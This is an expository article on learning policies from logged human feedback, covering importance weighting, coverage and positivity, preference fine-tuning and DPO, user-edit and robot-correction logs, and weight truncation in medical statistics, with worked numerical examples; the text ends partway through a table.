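# Acting conservatively when logged human feedback poorly covers what a policy will do

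## What does a policy learner know from logged human feedback, and where does it go wrong?

Learning from logged human feedback means choosing or training a decision-making system using a stored record of what an earlier system did and how people reacted. People may have rated the system's actions, compared two of them, or corrected them, for instance by editing a draft. Hospitals, online shops and AI assistant companies all hold such records. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions to earn reward, this is called offline learning because the learner can't try anything new. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give the usual reason for accepting this limit. When patients or users are part of the environment, good simulators of them are hard to build, and experiments on them can do harm. Learning from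 a log of normal operations avoids both problems. Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, note that coding and writing assistants collect such logs in ordinary use, since their users edit what they get.

The earlier system took some actions thousands of times and others hardly ever, so a learner that relies on its estimates for the rare ones will tend to choose actions that only look good by chance. Several fields have worked on this problem. Medical statisticians have methods for patients who almost never receive a treatment, and "doubly robust" estimators combine a prediction model with a reweighting of the data. Other approaches rank options by a low plausible value instead of the best estimate, or penalise a language model for moving away from its starting point.

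### Policies, propensities and weights

Let x stand for the situation, such as a patient's history or a request to an assistant. The system takes an action a, and a person's reaction supplies the feedback r, a number where higher is better. A policy π is a rule that gives each action a probability π(a|x) in each situation. The logging policy π₀, also known as the behaviour policy, is the one that produced the record. The target policy π is the one that somebody wants to evaluate or learn. Its value is the average feedback it would earn if it ran:

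V(π) = average over situations x of Σₐ π(a|x) · r̄(x, a)

Here r̄(x, a) is the mean feedback for action a in situation x, which nobody knows exactly. In the set-up of Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, each of the n entries in the log holds a situation, the action taken, the feedback, and the propensity π₀(a|x), meaning the probability with which the logging policy took that action. From these one can estimate the value of a policy that never ran:

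V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ w(xᵢ, aᵢ) · rᵢ, where w(x, a) = π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)

The ratio w = π(a|x)/π₀(a|x) is the importance weight. If the target policy would take an action twice as often as the logging policy did, every record of that action counts double. The correction is exact on average because the logging policy produces action a with probability π₀(a|x), and multiplying that propensity by the weight leaves π(a|x), the target policy's own probability. This requires π₀(a|x) to be above zero wherever π(a|x) is, a condition that machine learning researchers call full support and medical statisticians call positivity or overlap.

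The formula also requires stored propensities, which are often missing. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) trains a language model on logged responses to users without an exact correction of this sort, because the interaction logs don't contain the necessary probability ratios.

Coverage is how well the log represents the actions that a target policy would take. One way to put a number on it is the coverage coefficient, the average importance weight when the actions come from the target policy:

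C(π) = average over x of Σₐ π(a|x) · w(x, a)

A large coefficient means poor coverage. For a policy that always takes the same action in a single situation, the coefficient is one divided by that action's propensity. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, use the largest ratio instead of the average, but the two definitions agree in this simple case. Coverage depends on both the log and the target policy, so a log that covers one policy very well may hardly cover another.

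The weights also affect how far off an estimate may be. Jiang and Xie give an error bound that scales with √(W/n), where W is the largest importance weight and n is the number of records. A policy with weights up to 200 therefore needs about 200 times as many records as one with weights near 1 for the same guarantee. The bound gets worse when the system acts many times in a row, because the weights multiply. Suppose the logging policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at every step, and the target policy always takes the first. After ten steps, a record containing only the first action has a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

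### Impossible actions and rare ones

An action may be missing from a log because the logging policy could not take it, or because the action was possible but uncommon and the sample happens not to include it. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, gives a clinical example of the first cause. Current guidelines rule out clot-dissolving treatment for patients who arrive more than 24 hours after their stroke. If doctors follow the rule, no registry will contain data on how such patients fare on the treatment, however many of them it enrols.

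Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, formally distinguish the two. Deterministic positivity requires that π₀(a|x) ≥ ε > 0 for every situation x that occurs in the population. Stochastic positivity requires that each action appear at least once in the sample's records for each situation. If deterministic positivity fails, the quantity of interest is not identifiable, so even unlimited data of the same kind would not determine it. If only stochastic positivity fails, the quantity is identifiable but hard to estimate, and more data or a well-chosen statistical model can help.

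The data alone cannot show which failure has occurred. Zivich and colleagues give a small table in which one group has fifteen treated people and no untreated ones. It may be impossible for anyone in that group to go untreated, or each person may have a 1% chance of it, in which case a sample of fifteen would still contain no untreated person about 86% of the time. Telling these apart requires outside knowledge, which for an AI assistant would mean knowing its filters and sampling settings. The distinction affects what to do next. When a treatment is impossible for some patients, medical researchers usually change the question, for example by leaving those patients out.

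Importance weighting has no records to weight for an action the log cannot contain, so that action contributes exactly zero to the estimate. Whether this makes a policy look better or worse than it is depends on the feedback scale. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example with feedback between −1 and 0, where zero is the best possible score. A good policy has a true value of −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. If the bad policy puts 60% of its probability on actions the log cannot contain, and each of those actions earns −1, then its estimate leaves out −0.6 and comes to −0.1. The two policies tie, and even unlimited data does not separate them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same omission makes a policy look worse than it is, but this accidental caution disappears if someone rescales the ratings.

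### A log with three replies

Rare actions lead to error in another way. Suppose an assistant receives the same kind of request 1,000 times and has three standard replies. The user either accepts the reply (r = 1) or corrects it (r = 0). The logging policy gives reply A with probability 0.9, B with probability 0.095 and C with probability 0.005, and the counts in this log happen to match those propensities exactly, at 900, 95 and 5.

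| Reply | Times given | Accepted uncorrected | Observed rate | True rate | Importance weight of "always this reply" | Standard error of the weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 567 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.1 | 0.017 |
| B | 95 | 70 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 10.5 | 0.083 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 200 | 0.28 |

The learner has only the observed acceptance rates, not the true ones. If it picks the reply with the highest observed rate, it picks C, which users actually accept only 40% of the time. That is 30 percentage points worse than B, the best reply, and about 24 points worse than keeping the logging policy, whose true acceptance rate is a little under 64%.

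A reply with a true acceptance rate of 0.40 has about a 9% chance of being accepted at least four times in five trials (5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵). That is the chance for one rare reply, but a learner usually searches over many. With ten replies like C, each tried five times, the chance that at least one of them reaches 80% acceptance is about 60%, and with fifty it is about 99%. The learner then picks out whichever rare reply did well by chance.

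Rashidinejad and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, build a proof on this pattern. Their log contains one common action, which is also the best, and many rare ones, and choosing the action with the highest average does poorly with high probability. Chen and colleagues get a similar result from two actions, with mean rewards of 1 and 0 and normally distributed noise of variance 1. All but one of the N records are of the better action. Its average falls below 1 half the time, and the single record of the worse action is 1 or more at least 15% of the time, so the expected loss is at least 0.075 however large N becomes. The log covers the best action almost perfectly, but the poorly covered alternative causes the harm, so Chen and colleagues rank actions by a lower confidence bound, which is the estimate minus a margin of error.

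Importance weighting does not correct the choice. The weighted estimate for "always C" is 4 × 200 / 1,000, or 0.80 again, and each acceptance of C adds 0.2 to it. The weights do reveal the uncertainty, however. For a policy that always takes one action with true acceptance rate p and propensity q, the standard error of the weighted estimate is √((p/q − p²)/n). With the true rates and the same 1,000 records, this is 0.28 for always C and 0.017 for always A. A learner that compares only the estimates ignores this sixteenfold difference.

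A larger log would help here because there are only three replies. With ten times the data and the same propensities, C would have about fifty trials, and the chance of it reaching 80% would be below one in ten million. But a language model can produce so many different responses that almost any complete one will appear in the log once or not at all, and a longer log mostly adds new rare responses.

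### Why this differs from ordinary overfitting

Any flexible model can fit noise, so the standard practice in machine learning is to hold back some data and test on it. This works well for prediction because each held-out example can be used to score any model. If a photograph is labelled "cat", we can tell whether any given classifier got it right. Jiang and Xie explain that, as a result, the measured error rate of any classifier fixed in advance lies within about 0.043 of the true rate with 95% probability when there are 1,000 held-out examples.

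A log of actions lacks this property. When the assistant gave reply A, the log recorded the user's reaction to A but not how the same user would have reacted to C. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* (Watson, Glass and Petito, 2025) describes the same obstacle in its own field, the fundamental problem of causal inference, which is that one can never observe both potential outcomes for the same person. If all 1,000 users had judged all three replies, the standard error for C would have been about 0.015, but only five users judged C. Holding back half the log for a test would leave two or three records of C, so the test would be fair but nearly useless.

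Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models*, give the extra loss a term of its own. They split a learned policy's shortfall into three parts:

shortfall = approximation error + estimation error + bandit error

The approximation error arises because the model class may not contain the best policy, and the estimation error arises because the data are finite and noisy. Both occur in ordinary supervised learning. The bandit error is the difference in value between the policy one would learn from feedback on every action and the policy one learns from feedback on the chosen actions alone. It can be negative, because if the logging policy was nearly optimal and the feedback was very noisy, copying that policy's choices may work better than learning from the feedback.

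They also show that bandit error can be large even when every action has a decent propensity. Suppose a very flexible model is trained on a log in which no two situations are alike and ratings run from one to five. Because every rating is positive, the model maximises the weighted estimate by giving probability one to whichever action was logged in each situation, good or bad. If the logging policy had happened to draw other actions, the "best" policy would have been different, even with the same users. Predicting the feedback first and then choosing the action with the highest prediction avoids this problem. But the guarantee that Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove for that approach multiplies the typical prediction error by 2/√τ, where τ is the smallest propensity. At the 0.005 of reply C the multiplier is about 28, so poor coverage still weakens the guarantee by magnifying the prediction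 error.

Published research partly shows how much this matters in practice. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) looked at 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* that report gains from data-driven policies. All but two relied on a fitted model to fill in the outcomes of actions that nobody took. The "winner's curse" is that the option that wins a comparison of noisy estimates tends to be overestimated. They also simulated the placement of refugees in cities, using data built so that no placement rule could beat random assignment. The usual method still reported employment gains of around 60%, within the 22–75% range reported in published work on the real problem.

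Splitting the data, so that one model is used to choose the policy and a separate one to evaluate it, prevents this if the errors are pure noise, as they are for the plain averages in the three-reply log. But modern prediction methods also share systematic errors. To avoid fitting noise, they pull their estimates towards zero where data are scarce, and two models trained on separate halves of a log will do so in much the same places. The chosen policy then drifts towards cases where the error makes it look better, and the same error inflates the second model's estimate. The simulation shows that the older method, which relies on a fitted model, can report a gain of that size where none exists. It does not prove that the real refugee programmes achieved nothing, and one of the research groups concerned has since produced estimates that do not depend on a fitted model, to provide stronger evidence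 for its gains.

### When the actions are pieces of text

Preference fine-tuning applies the same scheme to language models. The situation x is a prompt and the action y is a whole response. People see two responses to a prompt and pick the better one, and the log stores the winner y⁺ and the loser y⁻. The usual way to turn such choices into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that only the difference in reward affects the choice:

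P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

A response whose reward is one point higher wins about 73% of the time. A reward model is a model, generally a neural network, that learns to score responses from such judgments. Training adjusts it so that the logged choices become as probable as possible, which means maximising

Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

over the comparisons in the log. Chen and colleagues point out a limit built into this. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of the probabilities, so comparisons cannot reveal whether both responses were good or both were poor.

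The developer then trains the language model to score well, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, the model from which the fine-tuning starts:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses that the new policy produces, and β sets the strength of the penalty. This objective has an exact solution, π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy raises the reference model's probabilities for high-scoring responses and lowers them for low-scoring ones, more strongly when β is small.

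Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses that solution to do without a separate reward model. The derivation in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) has two steps: find the optimal policy, then solve the equation for the reward and put the result into the Bradley-Terry model. Both responses in a comparison share a prompt, so Z(x) drops out, and what remains is a loss in terms of the policy alone:

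loss = −Σ log σ( β log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)) )

None of these formulas includes how often similar responses appear in the log. A reward model will score any text, including text unlike anything people compared, without giving a margin of error. Chen and colleagues call this failure to account for reward uncertainty a major caveat of the standard method. The KL penalty measures divergence from the reference model, which may not be the model that wrote the logged responses. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) treats the two as separate policies. Where they differ, π_ref may give a fairly high probability to kinds of responses that nobody compared, and a policy can favour those responses while incurring only a small KL penalty.

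## What do users' corrections tell a learner, and about which responses?

Developers usually have to pay people to compare responses, but users correct responses for free because they need the result. When an assistant drafts an email and the user rewrites part of it before sending it, the developer can store the request x, the draft y and the version the user sent, y′. If the user sends the draft unchanged, y′ = y. Misra and colleagues point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that this record can serve as any of three kinds of feedback that researchers normally study separately.

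### One edit, three readings

A developer can treat the edited text y′ as a demonstration of what the system should have written, and train the policy π to maximise Σ log π(y′|x), the total log-probability of the edited texts. This assumes that users keep editing until y′ is close to the best response.

If the edit is treated as a comparison, it shows only that y′ is better than the draft y. The pair goes into the DPO loss with y′ as the preferred response and y as the rejected one. This requires only that the user improved the draft, so y′ may still be far from good.

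The size of a user's edit can be treated as a cost that measures how bad the draft was. Misra and colleagues use the Levenshtein distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. The developer fits a model to these costs and trains the policy to write drafts with a low predicted cost, with the usual KL penalty. This method assumes that worse drafts need larger edits, but a serious error, such as a wrong digit in an invoice, can be fixed with one replacement, while a change of tone may affect every line. The method also treats every unedited draft as perfect, including those sent to people who never give feedback.

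In the three-reply log, users accepted 641 of the 1,000 replies and corrected 359. An imitation learner trains on all 1,000 final texts. Only four of those texts are unedited copies of reply C, so the new policy will write C about 0.4% of the time, and C's 80% acceptance rate, which is high by luck, does little harm. But the policy will also keep writing A in most cases, even though B is better.

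DPO learns nothing from the 641 acceptances, because when y′ = y the two terms in its loss cancel and the loss is the same for every policy. The other 359 pairs push A down 333 times, B 25 times and C once. If users write their own corrections, no pair compares one standard reply with another. A cost model uses all the records. If each correction counts as 1 and each acceptance as 0, the averages are 0.37 for A, 0.26 for B and 0.20 for C. With a weak KL penalty, the policy therefore picks C, the same mistake as before.

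In every case, the old system wrote the draft. A cost gives information about that draft alone. A demonstration or comparison also involves y′, which the old system might almost never have written. Edits therefore extend the log beyond the old system's outputs, but only as far as users chose to go from the drafts they got. Since 333 of the 359 corrections start from reply A, most of the new texts will be variants of A.

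### What the theory assumes about users

To compare the readings, Misra and colleagues need a model of how people edit. Let q(y′|x, y) be the probability that a user turns draft y into y′, and let c(x, y) be the average edit cost of y. The best policy under a KL penalty is then π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(−c(x, y)/β) / Z(x), which is the solution from the previous section with the negative cost as the reward. Their main assumption, the balance equation, links the two:

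q(y′|x, y) / q(y|x, y′) = π*(y′|x) / π*(y|x)

Under one assumption, if the best policy is four times as likely to write a short email as a long one, then users who receive the long email must be four times as likely to edit it into the short one as users who receive the short email are to edit it into the long one. A second assumption is that users rewrite any draft into the single best response with probability at least γ.

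From these assumptions they prove that a round of editing moves any policy closer to the best one, multiplying the total variation distance between them by at most 1 − γ. This distance is 0 when two policies behave identically and 1 when they never give the same response. If the old system is at distance 0.5 and γ is 0.3, the edited texts are at distance 0.35 at most.

The balance equation is hard to satisfy because β appears in π*, so the way people edit has to match the strength of the KL penalty. Misra and colleagues give an example with N possible responses, one of them best, where every change has the same cost. With 100 responses, a cost of 1 and γ = 0.1, their formula requires β to be about 0.04. In practice, developers usually choose β by trial, and nothing ensures that users' edits match it.

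The assumption does justify putting edits into DPO, which isn't obvious. Analyses of preference fine-tuning usually suppose that both responses in a pair are independent samples from the reference model. In an edit pair, the system wrote one and a person made the other out of it. The same two texts can therefore meet in two ways: the system wrote y and the user changed it to y′, or the reverse. The chance that y′ is the winner is the share of the first way in the total (leaving out x for brevity):

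P(y′ beats y) = π_ref(y) q(y′|y) / [π_ref(y) q(y′|y) + π_ref(y′) q(y|y′)] = σ((c(y) − c(y′)) / β)

The last step uses the balance equation, after which the π_ref terms cancel, leaving the Bradley-Terry model with lower cost in place of higher reward. If users don't satisfy the balance equation, this derivation fails and doesn't justify the DPO loss.

### Three bounds, three kinds of missing data

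For each reading, Misra and colleagues work out how many edits are enough to bring the trained policy close to π*. The bounds differ mainly in one term, which measures what is missing from the log.

| Reading | Main term in the bound | When the term is small |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | (1 − γ) × distance between π_ref and π* | The old system was already good, or users rewrite thoroughly |
| Comparison | Preference coverage coefficient | Logged pairs expose the errors of every candidate policy |
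| Cost | Coverage coefficient of π* × complexity of the cost model | The old system often wrote what the best policy would write |

With enough data, imitation reproduces the old system's responses after one round of editing. The remaining gap is the smaller of the term in the first row and a similar term with a square root, and more edits of the same kind do not close it.

DPO has no such floor, and γ does not appear in its bound, but it does have a coverage requirement. A candidate policy's implied cost differences can be wrong on the logged pairs and also on the pairs that the candidate and the best policy would produce. The preference coverage coefficient limits how many times larger the second error can be than the first, for any candidate. It is large if even one candidate looks accurate on the log but is badly wrong on the other pairs. Misra and colleagues expect it to be small if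 all candidates stay near π_ref.

The DPO bound has another factor, 1/σ′(V)², where σ′ is the slope of the σ curve and V grows with the limit on how far a candidate policy may raise a response's probability above the reference model's. The factor is about 26 at V = 1 and about 22,600 at V = 5, so the guarantee weakens rapidly as that limit rises.

The coverage term for costs is the average squared importance weight under the old system. This equals the coverage coefficient C(π*) from the previous section, so the log has to cover only the best policy, not the other candidates. Researchers call this a single-policy guarantee. It depends on pessimism, which means choosing the policy that minimises the highest cost predicted by any model still consistent with the log. In the three-reply log, reply C received one correction in five trials, which is still consistent with a true cost of 0.6, so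 C would no longer appear to have the lowest cost.

Misra and colleagues analysed this pessimistic method but did not run it, because they consider the highest plausible cost impractical to compute in general. Their experiment tests imitation and DPO instead, so the method that protects best against thin coverage is supported only by a proof. Using sets of plausible reward models raises the same computational difficulty.

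### An experiment with simulated editors

The experiment covers two tasks, summarising articles and writing emails. Each article comes from one of four sources, and each source has its own list of style preferences, such as bullet points and brevity. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, writes a draft without seeing the list. A larger one, Qwen 3 32B, plays the user and edits the draft to match the list. A "strong" user applies the whole list, while a "weak" one applies a random part of it each time.

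Misra and colleagues collected 20,000 logged examples for summarisation and 10,000 for email, separately for each type of user. They then measured how much a strong user had to edit the trained model's output on 200 new examples, in three runs. The numbers below are edit distances divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better and values can exceed 1.

| Method | Summaries, strong editor's log | Summaries, weak editor's log | Emails, strong editor's log | Emails, weak editor's log |
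|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Live choice among the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The imitation results fit the theory well. On summaries, imitating the strong editor cut the cost by more than 40%, while imitating the weak editor barely reduced it, as the (1 − γ) term suggests. The DPO results fit less well. DPO's bound does not depend on how thoroughly users edit, yet on summaries DPO did worse with the strong editor's log than with the weak editor's, and worse than no training.

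One possible reason is that DPO's loss depends only on how likely the edited text is relative to the draft. If training halves the probability of the edited text and cuts the draft's to an eighth, the loss improves, although both texts have become less likely and the lost probability has gone to texts that nobody logged. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model, describes this problem and says it is worst when the two texts differ little. That would apply to light edits, but strong users of the summariser changed almost as many words as the draft contained.

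*Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024), which trains translation models on human translators' corrections, offers an explanation that suits heavy edits better. If both texts are unlikely under the model, a preference loss ranks them correctly but leaves both unlikely. The paper's best results came from first training the model to imitate the corrected translations, which makes them likely, and then applying the preference loss. The combined loss in the summary experiment does both at once. Misra and colleagues also found that their DPO and combined models tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit. They trimmed the repetition before scoring, so the costs in the table are for the trimmed outputs.

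The combination isn't always better. With the weak editor's emails it scored 0.49, no better than no training, while DPO alone reached 0.34. Misra and colleagues suspect that the weight between the two losses is to blame. They chose it by how well the model predicted held-out edits, not by how much editing its own drafts needed. The method in the last row of the table avoids the choice by trying all three trained models on live users and moving towards the one whose drafts need the least editing. Its worst shortfall across the four columns was almost the same as that of the combined loss (0.159 against 0.161), but it needs new feedback, which a purely offline learner doesn't have.

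The main pattern held when a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, simulated the user at test time. Both tests used only simulated users, which are more consistent than most people because they follow a fixed list of preferences.

### Corrections that are partly the robot's own

Robots supply a second kind of correction log, in which a person changes an action while the robot is moving. A user who takes over completely produces a demonstration. Someone who only nudges the robot leaves a mixture in the log:

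recorded action = (1 − α) × robot's action + α × user's preferred action

*Who Taught the Robot That?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) studies such logs with scripted users in simulation. At a correction strength α of 0.3, the recorded action is 70% the robot's own and 30% the user's preferred action. If the robot is moving at 0.02 units per step and the user wants 0.05, the log records 0.029, and a learner that imitates the log will move at that speed. The record is better read as a comparison, since 0.029 is closer than 0.02 to what the user wants. A learner could also solve for the preferred action, but only if it knows α and the log includes the robot's original action. At α = 0.3, solving multiplies any error in the recorded action by more than three.

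The robot's share also reflects what earlier users taught it. Pathak and Krishna trained a robot on three users in turn and then tried to remove one user's influence. They measured error against the robot that would have resulted had that user never taken part, which they computed by rerunning the simulation. Deleting the user's data and retraining left an error of 3.8 thousandths of a unit with takeovers and 4.7 with nudges. As a control, they had every user correct the original, untaught robot, so that no correction could depend on an earlier one. The takeover error stayed at 3.8, while the nudge error fell to 2.3. About half of the nudge error therefore came from one user's habits affecting another user's corrections.

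Giving the learner each remaining user's true preferred action did not solve the problem. At low correction strengths, it changed the distance to the target by −13% to +8%. This is because the removed user had also changed which situations the others saw and corrected, and better labels don't add corrections for situations the robot never reached.

Real people share control to a similar degree. In *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026), software blends the person's command with the robot's during each correction. The robot's average share was 0.50 with two experienced operators, both of them researchers on the study, and 0.57 with 14 novices. Yet these blended corrections trained better robots than full takeovers did. After five rounds of data from the experienced operators, the robot trained on blended corrections scooped almonds successfully in 50% of trials, compared with 15% for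 the robot trained on full takeovers, and put a can in a cupboard in 70%, compared with 40%.

One likely reason is coverage, since the blended movements were smoother and stayed 14% closer to earlier training data, leaving the policy less unfamiliar behavior to learn. When Smith and colleagues trained on the human part of the command alone, success on a simulated coffee-making task was 23% instead of 27%, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs. A nudge gives less information about the user's preference than a takeover, but that information is about behavior the policy already has data on.

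In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot and compared their actions with those of a well-trained reference policy. People's corrections were worse than both the reference policy's actions and people's demonstrations, which is a reason not to simply imitate the corrections. People also tended to step in after progress had stalled for a while. The robot's action at that moment was hardly worse than its actions at other times, so blaming the last action before a takeover will often be a mistake.

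Teegavarapu and colleagues instead give the robot a small bonus for trying what the person did, and in their tests this raised success by 10–50% over other methods. The bonus is optimistic about corrections, but the robot can test that optimism by acting, which a learner with only a log cannot do.

Corrections can carry over to new situations. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Sharing Corrections across Tasks*, used machine-learned corrections, not human ones, to train a model to adjust a robot's actions on 112 tasks, then tested it on 18 others. Success rose from 23% to between 50% and 58%. One version turned failure into success in 42% of episodes in scenes from its training tasks and in 27% of episodes in other scenes. Another version did so in 42% and 38%, so how much the benefit shrinks outside the training scenes depends a good deal on the method.

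### Why long responses are hard to cover

A language model writes one token, or word piece, at a time, so the weights multiply here too, as they do for any system that acts many times in a row:

w(x, y) = product over t of π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) / π₀(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)

If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to write each token of a 100-token response, the weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. A policy that always writes the same 100-token response, each token of which had about a 91% chance under the old policy, also has a coverage coefficient of about 13,800. A log of 20,000 old-policy responses to the same prompt would contain that response once or twice.

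Most differences between policies are less one-sided than this, so the coverage coefficient grows more slowly than in the extreme case. Suppose that at every step the old system chooses between two tokens with equal probability and the new one chooses with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. The ratios are 1.1 and 0.9, and each step multiplies the coefficient by (1.1² + 0.9²)/2 = 1.01. The coefficient is only 2.7 after 100 tokens, but it reaches about 145 after 500 and about 21,000 after 1,000. *VESPO* (2026), a paper on training language models with responses from an older version, makes the general point that the variance of the weight grows exponentially with length.

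That paper also criticises a common fix, which replaces the product of the token ratios with their geometric mean. If every token ratio is 1.1, a 100-token response and a 1,000-token response then both get a weight of 1.1, although their true weights are about 10⁴ and 10⁴¹.

Effective sample size turns this problem into a number of records. For weights w₁ to wₙ it is

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

ESS is n if all weights are equal and close to 1 if one weight is far larger than the rest. For the policy "always reply C" in the three-reply log, five records have a weight of 200 and the others have a weight of 0, so ESS = 1,000² / (5 × 200²) = 5. For "always A" it is 900. When the weights average 1, as they do here, ESS is n divided by the average squared weight, and that average estimates the coverage coefficient. With the two-word policies above, 20,000 logged responses are worth about 7,400 at 100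 tokens and less than one at 1,000.

*Stable Asynchrony* (2026), another paper on training with older responses, uses effective sample size (ESS) to detect when a few samples dominate an update. Practitioners often respond by capping large weights. This steadies the estimate and raises the ESS, but the capped weights no longer correct exactly for the difference between the policies.

A high effective sample size (ESS) does not prove good coverage. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tried to rank five language model setups on 4,961 real user prompts by reweighting logged responses. The raw ESS was below 1% of the sample in the worst cases, and smoothing the weights raised it above 80%. The reweighted estimates still put only 47% of pairs in the right order, about the same as guessing. Generating new responses and scoring them with a calibrated model judge put 94% in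 the right order.

ESS uses only the records in the log. Suppose 900 of the log's 1,000 records are of reply A, and a new policy gives A half the time and an entirely new reply D the other half. All 900 records of A get the same weight, so ESS is 900 out of 1,000, yet the log contains nothing about half of what the policy would do. The gap shows up in the average weight, which is 0.5 instead of 1, but many methods hide it by rescaling the weights to average 1. Landesberg and Narayan propose directly measuring the share of logged responses that look typical of the new policy. This share was between 19% and 49% for the set-ups that really differed, and they advise against relying on logged data when it is below 70%.

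They also found that the weights may be wrong. For a copy of the logging policy, every weight should be 1 and the effective sample size (ESS) should be 100%, but the probabilities they could compute gave an ESS of 26%.

Edited texts are hard to reweight because their propensity also depends on how the user edits, and nobody records the user's probabilities. In the user-edit experiment, the drafts cannot be reweighted either. The proofs of Misra and colleagues assume that the old system samples its drafts at random, but in the experiment it always picked the most probable next token. Each prompt therefore had one possible draft, with a propensity of 1, and every other response had a propensity of 0. Anything the models learned about other responses came from the users' edits and from similarities between articles.

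## How do medical researchers handle patients who almost never receive a treatment?

Doctors choose treatments to suit their patients, so some kinds of patients almost always receive a given treatment and others almost never do. Medical records cover some combinations of patient and treatment as thinly as the three-reply log covers reply C. Statisticians can limit how much the rare cases count, leave some patients out, study a milder change in treatment, or report a range instead of a single number. Most of these choices change the estimand, which is the quantity an analysis sets out to estimate, so researchers who overlook this may answer a different question from the one they meant to ask.

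### Checking for thin coverage

In the simplest medical case, the options are treatment and control. Let e(x) be the propensity of treatment for a patient with history x, so the propensity of control is 1 − e(x). Researchers usually want the average treatment effect, which is the mean outcome if everyone received the treatment minus the mean outcome if nobody did. The importance weights are then 1/e(x) for treated patients and 1/(1 − e(x)) for untreated ones. Positivity keeps both weights bounded. *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states it for this case as c₀ ≤ e(x) ≤ 1 − c₁, with c₀ and c₁ above zero.

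Hospitals don't record each patient's propensity, the probability of receiving the treatment, so researchers estimate it, often with a logistic regression that predicts treatment from the patient's history. The method assumes that the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

If treatment can change from visit to visit, positivity has to hold at every visit, for every history that patients have by then. Spreafico (2025), in *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models*, describes the weights that researchers usually prefer in this case:

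stabilised weight = product over visits of Pr(treatment received | earlier treatments) / Pr(treatment received | earlier treatments and health so far)

The numerator keeps most weights near 1, and their average should be close to 1 as well.

Researchers plot the estimated propensities of treated and untreated patients, because a range that contains only one group allows no comparison. They also inspect the weights. Spreafico treats an average weight far from 1, or any single weight of 20 or more, as a warning. Remiro-Azócar (2022), in *Two-stage matching-adjusted indirect comparison*, recommends the effective sample size as a convenient single-number check. Finally, researchers test whether weighting has made the two groups alike. For each characteristic, such as age, they divide the difference between the weighted group averages by the standard deviation, and they usually accept a result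 below 0.1.

These checks are needed at every visit because patients die or leave the study, and those who remain may differ from those who started. Coverage that is good at the first visit can therefore be poor later. *Longitudinal weighted and trimmed treatment effects with flip interventions* (2025) criticises the usual practice of excluding patients by their characteristics at the start, which misses problems that develop afterwards.

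Many researchers skip the checks. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, a review of 79 studies, found that 54 never mentioned positivity and only 20 reported checking it. The studies that used reinforcement learning, which most resemble policy learning from a log, left out the causal assumptions more often than those that used standard epidemiological methods.

### Capping large weights

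The simplest remedy is to cap large weights at some limit M, which medical researchers call truncation. Setting a floor of 0.05 on the propensities has the same effect as capping the weights at 20. Researchers often set the limits by percentile instead. A "1–99" truncation raises the lowest 1% of weights to the 1st percentile and lowers the highest 1% to the 99th.

There is some disagreement about what this does to the estimand. Liu and colleagues write that truncation keeps the original target population and accepts some bias, while Spreafico and Remiro-Azócar write that it shifts the target. A formula reconciles the two descriptions. For a policy π in a single situation, the capped estimate comes on average to

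Σₐ min(π(a), M · π₀(a)) · r̄(a)

For the policy "always reply C" and a cap of 20, the minimum is 20 × 0.005, or 0.1. The analyst wants the value of a policy that always gives C, but the capped estimate is the value of a policy that gives C a tenth of the time and earns zero otherwise.

Whether earning zero is good or bad depends on the scale, as it does for actions missing from the log. The table shows the estimates for the three replies on two scales, one that counts an acceptance as 1 and a correction as 0, and one that counts them as 0 and −1.

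| Policy | Weight | Gains, no cap | Gains, cap of 20 | Losses, no cap | Losses, cap of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1.1 | 0.63 | 0.63 | −0.37 | −0.37 |
| Always B | 10.5 | 0.74 | 0.74 | −0.26 | −0.26 |
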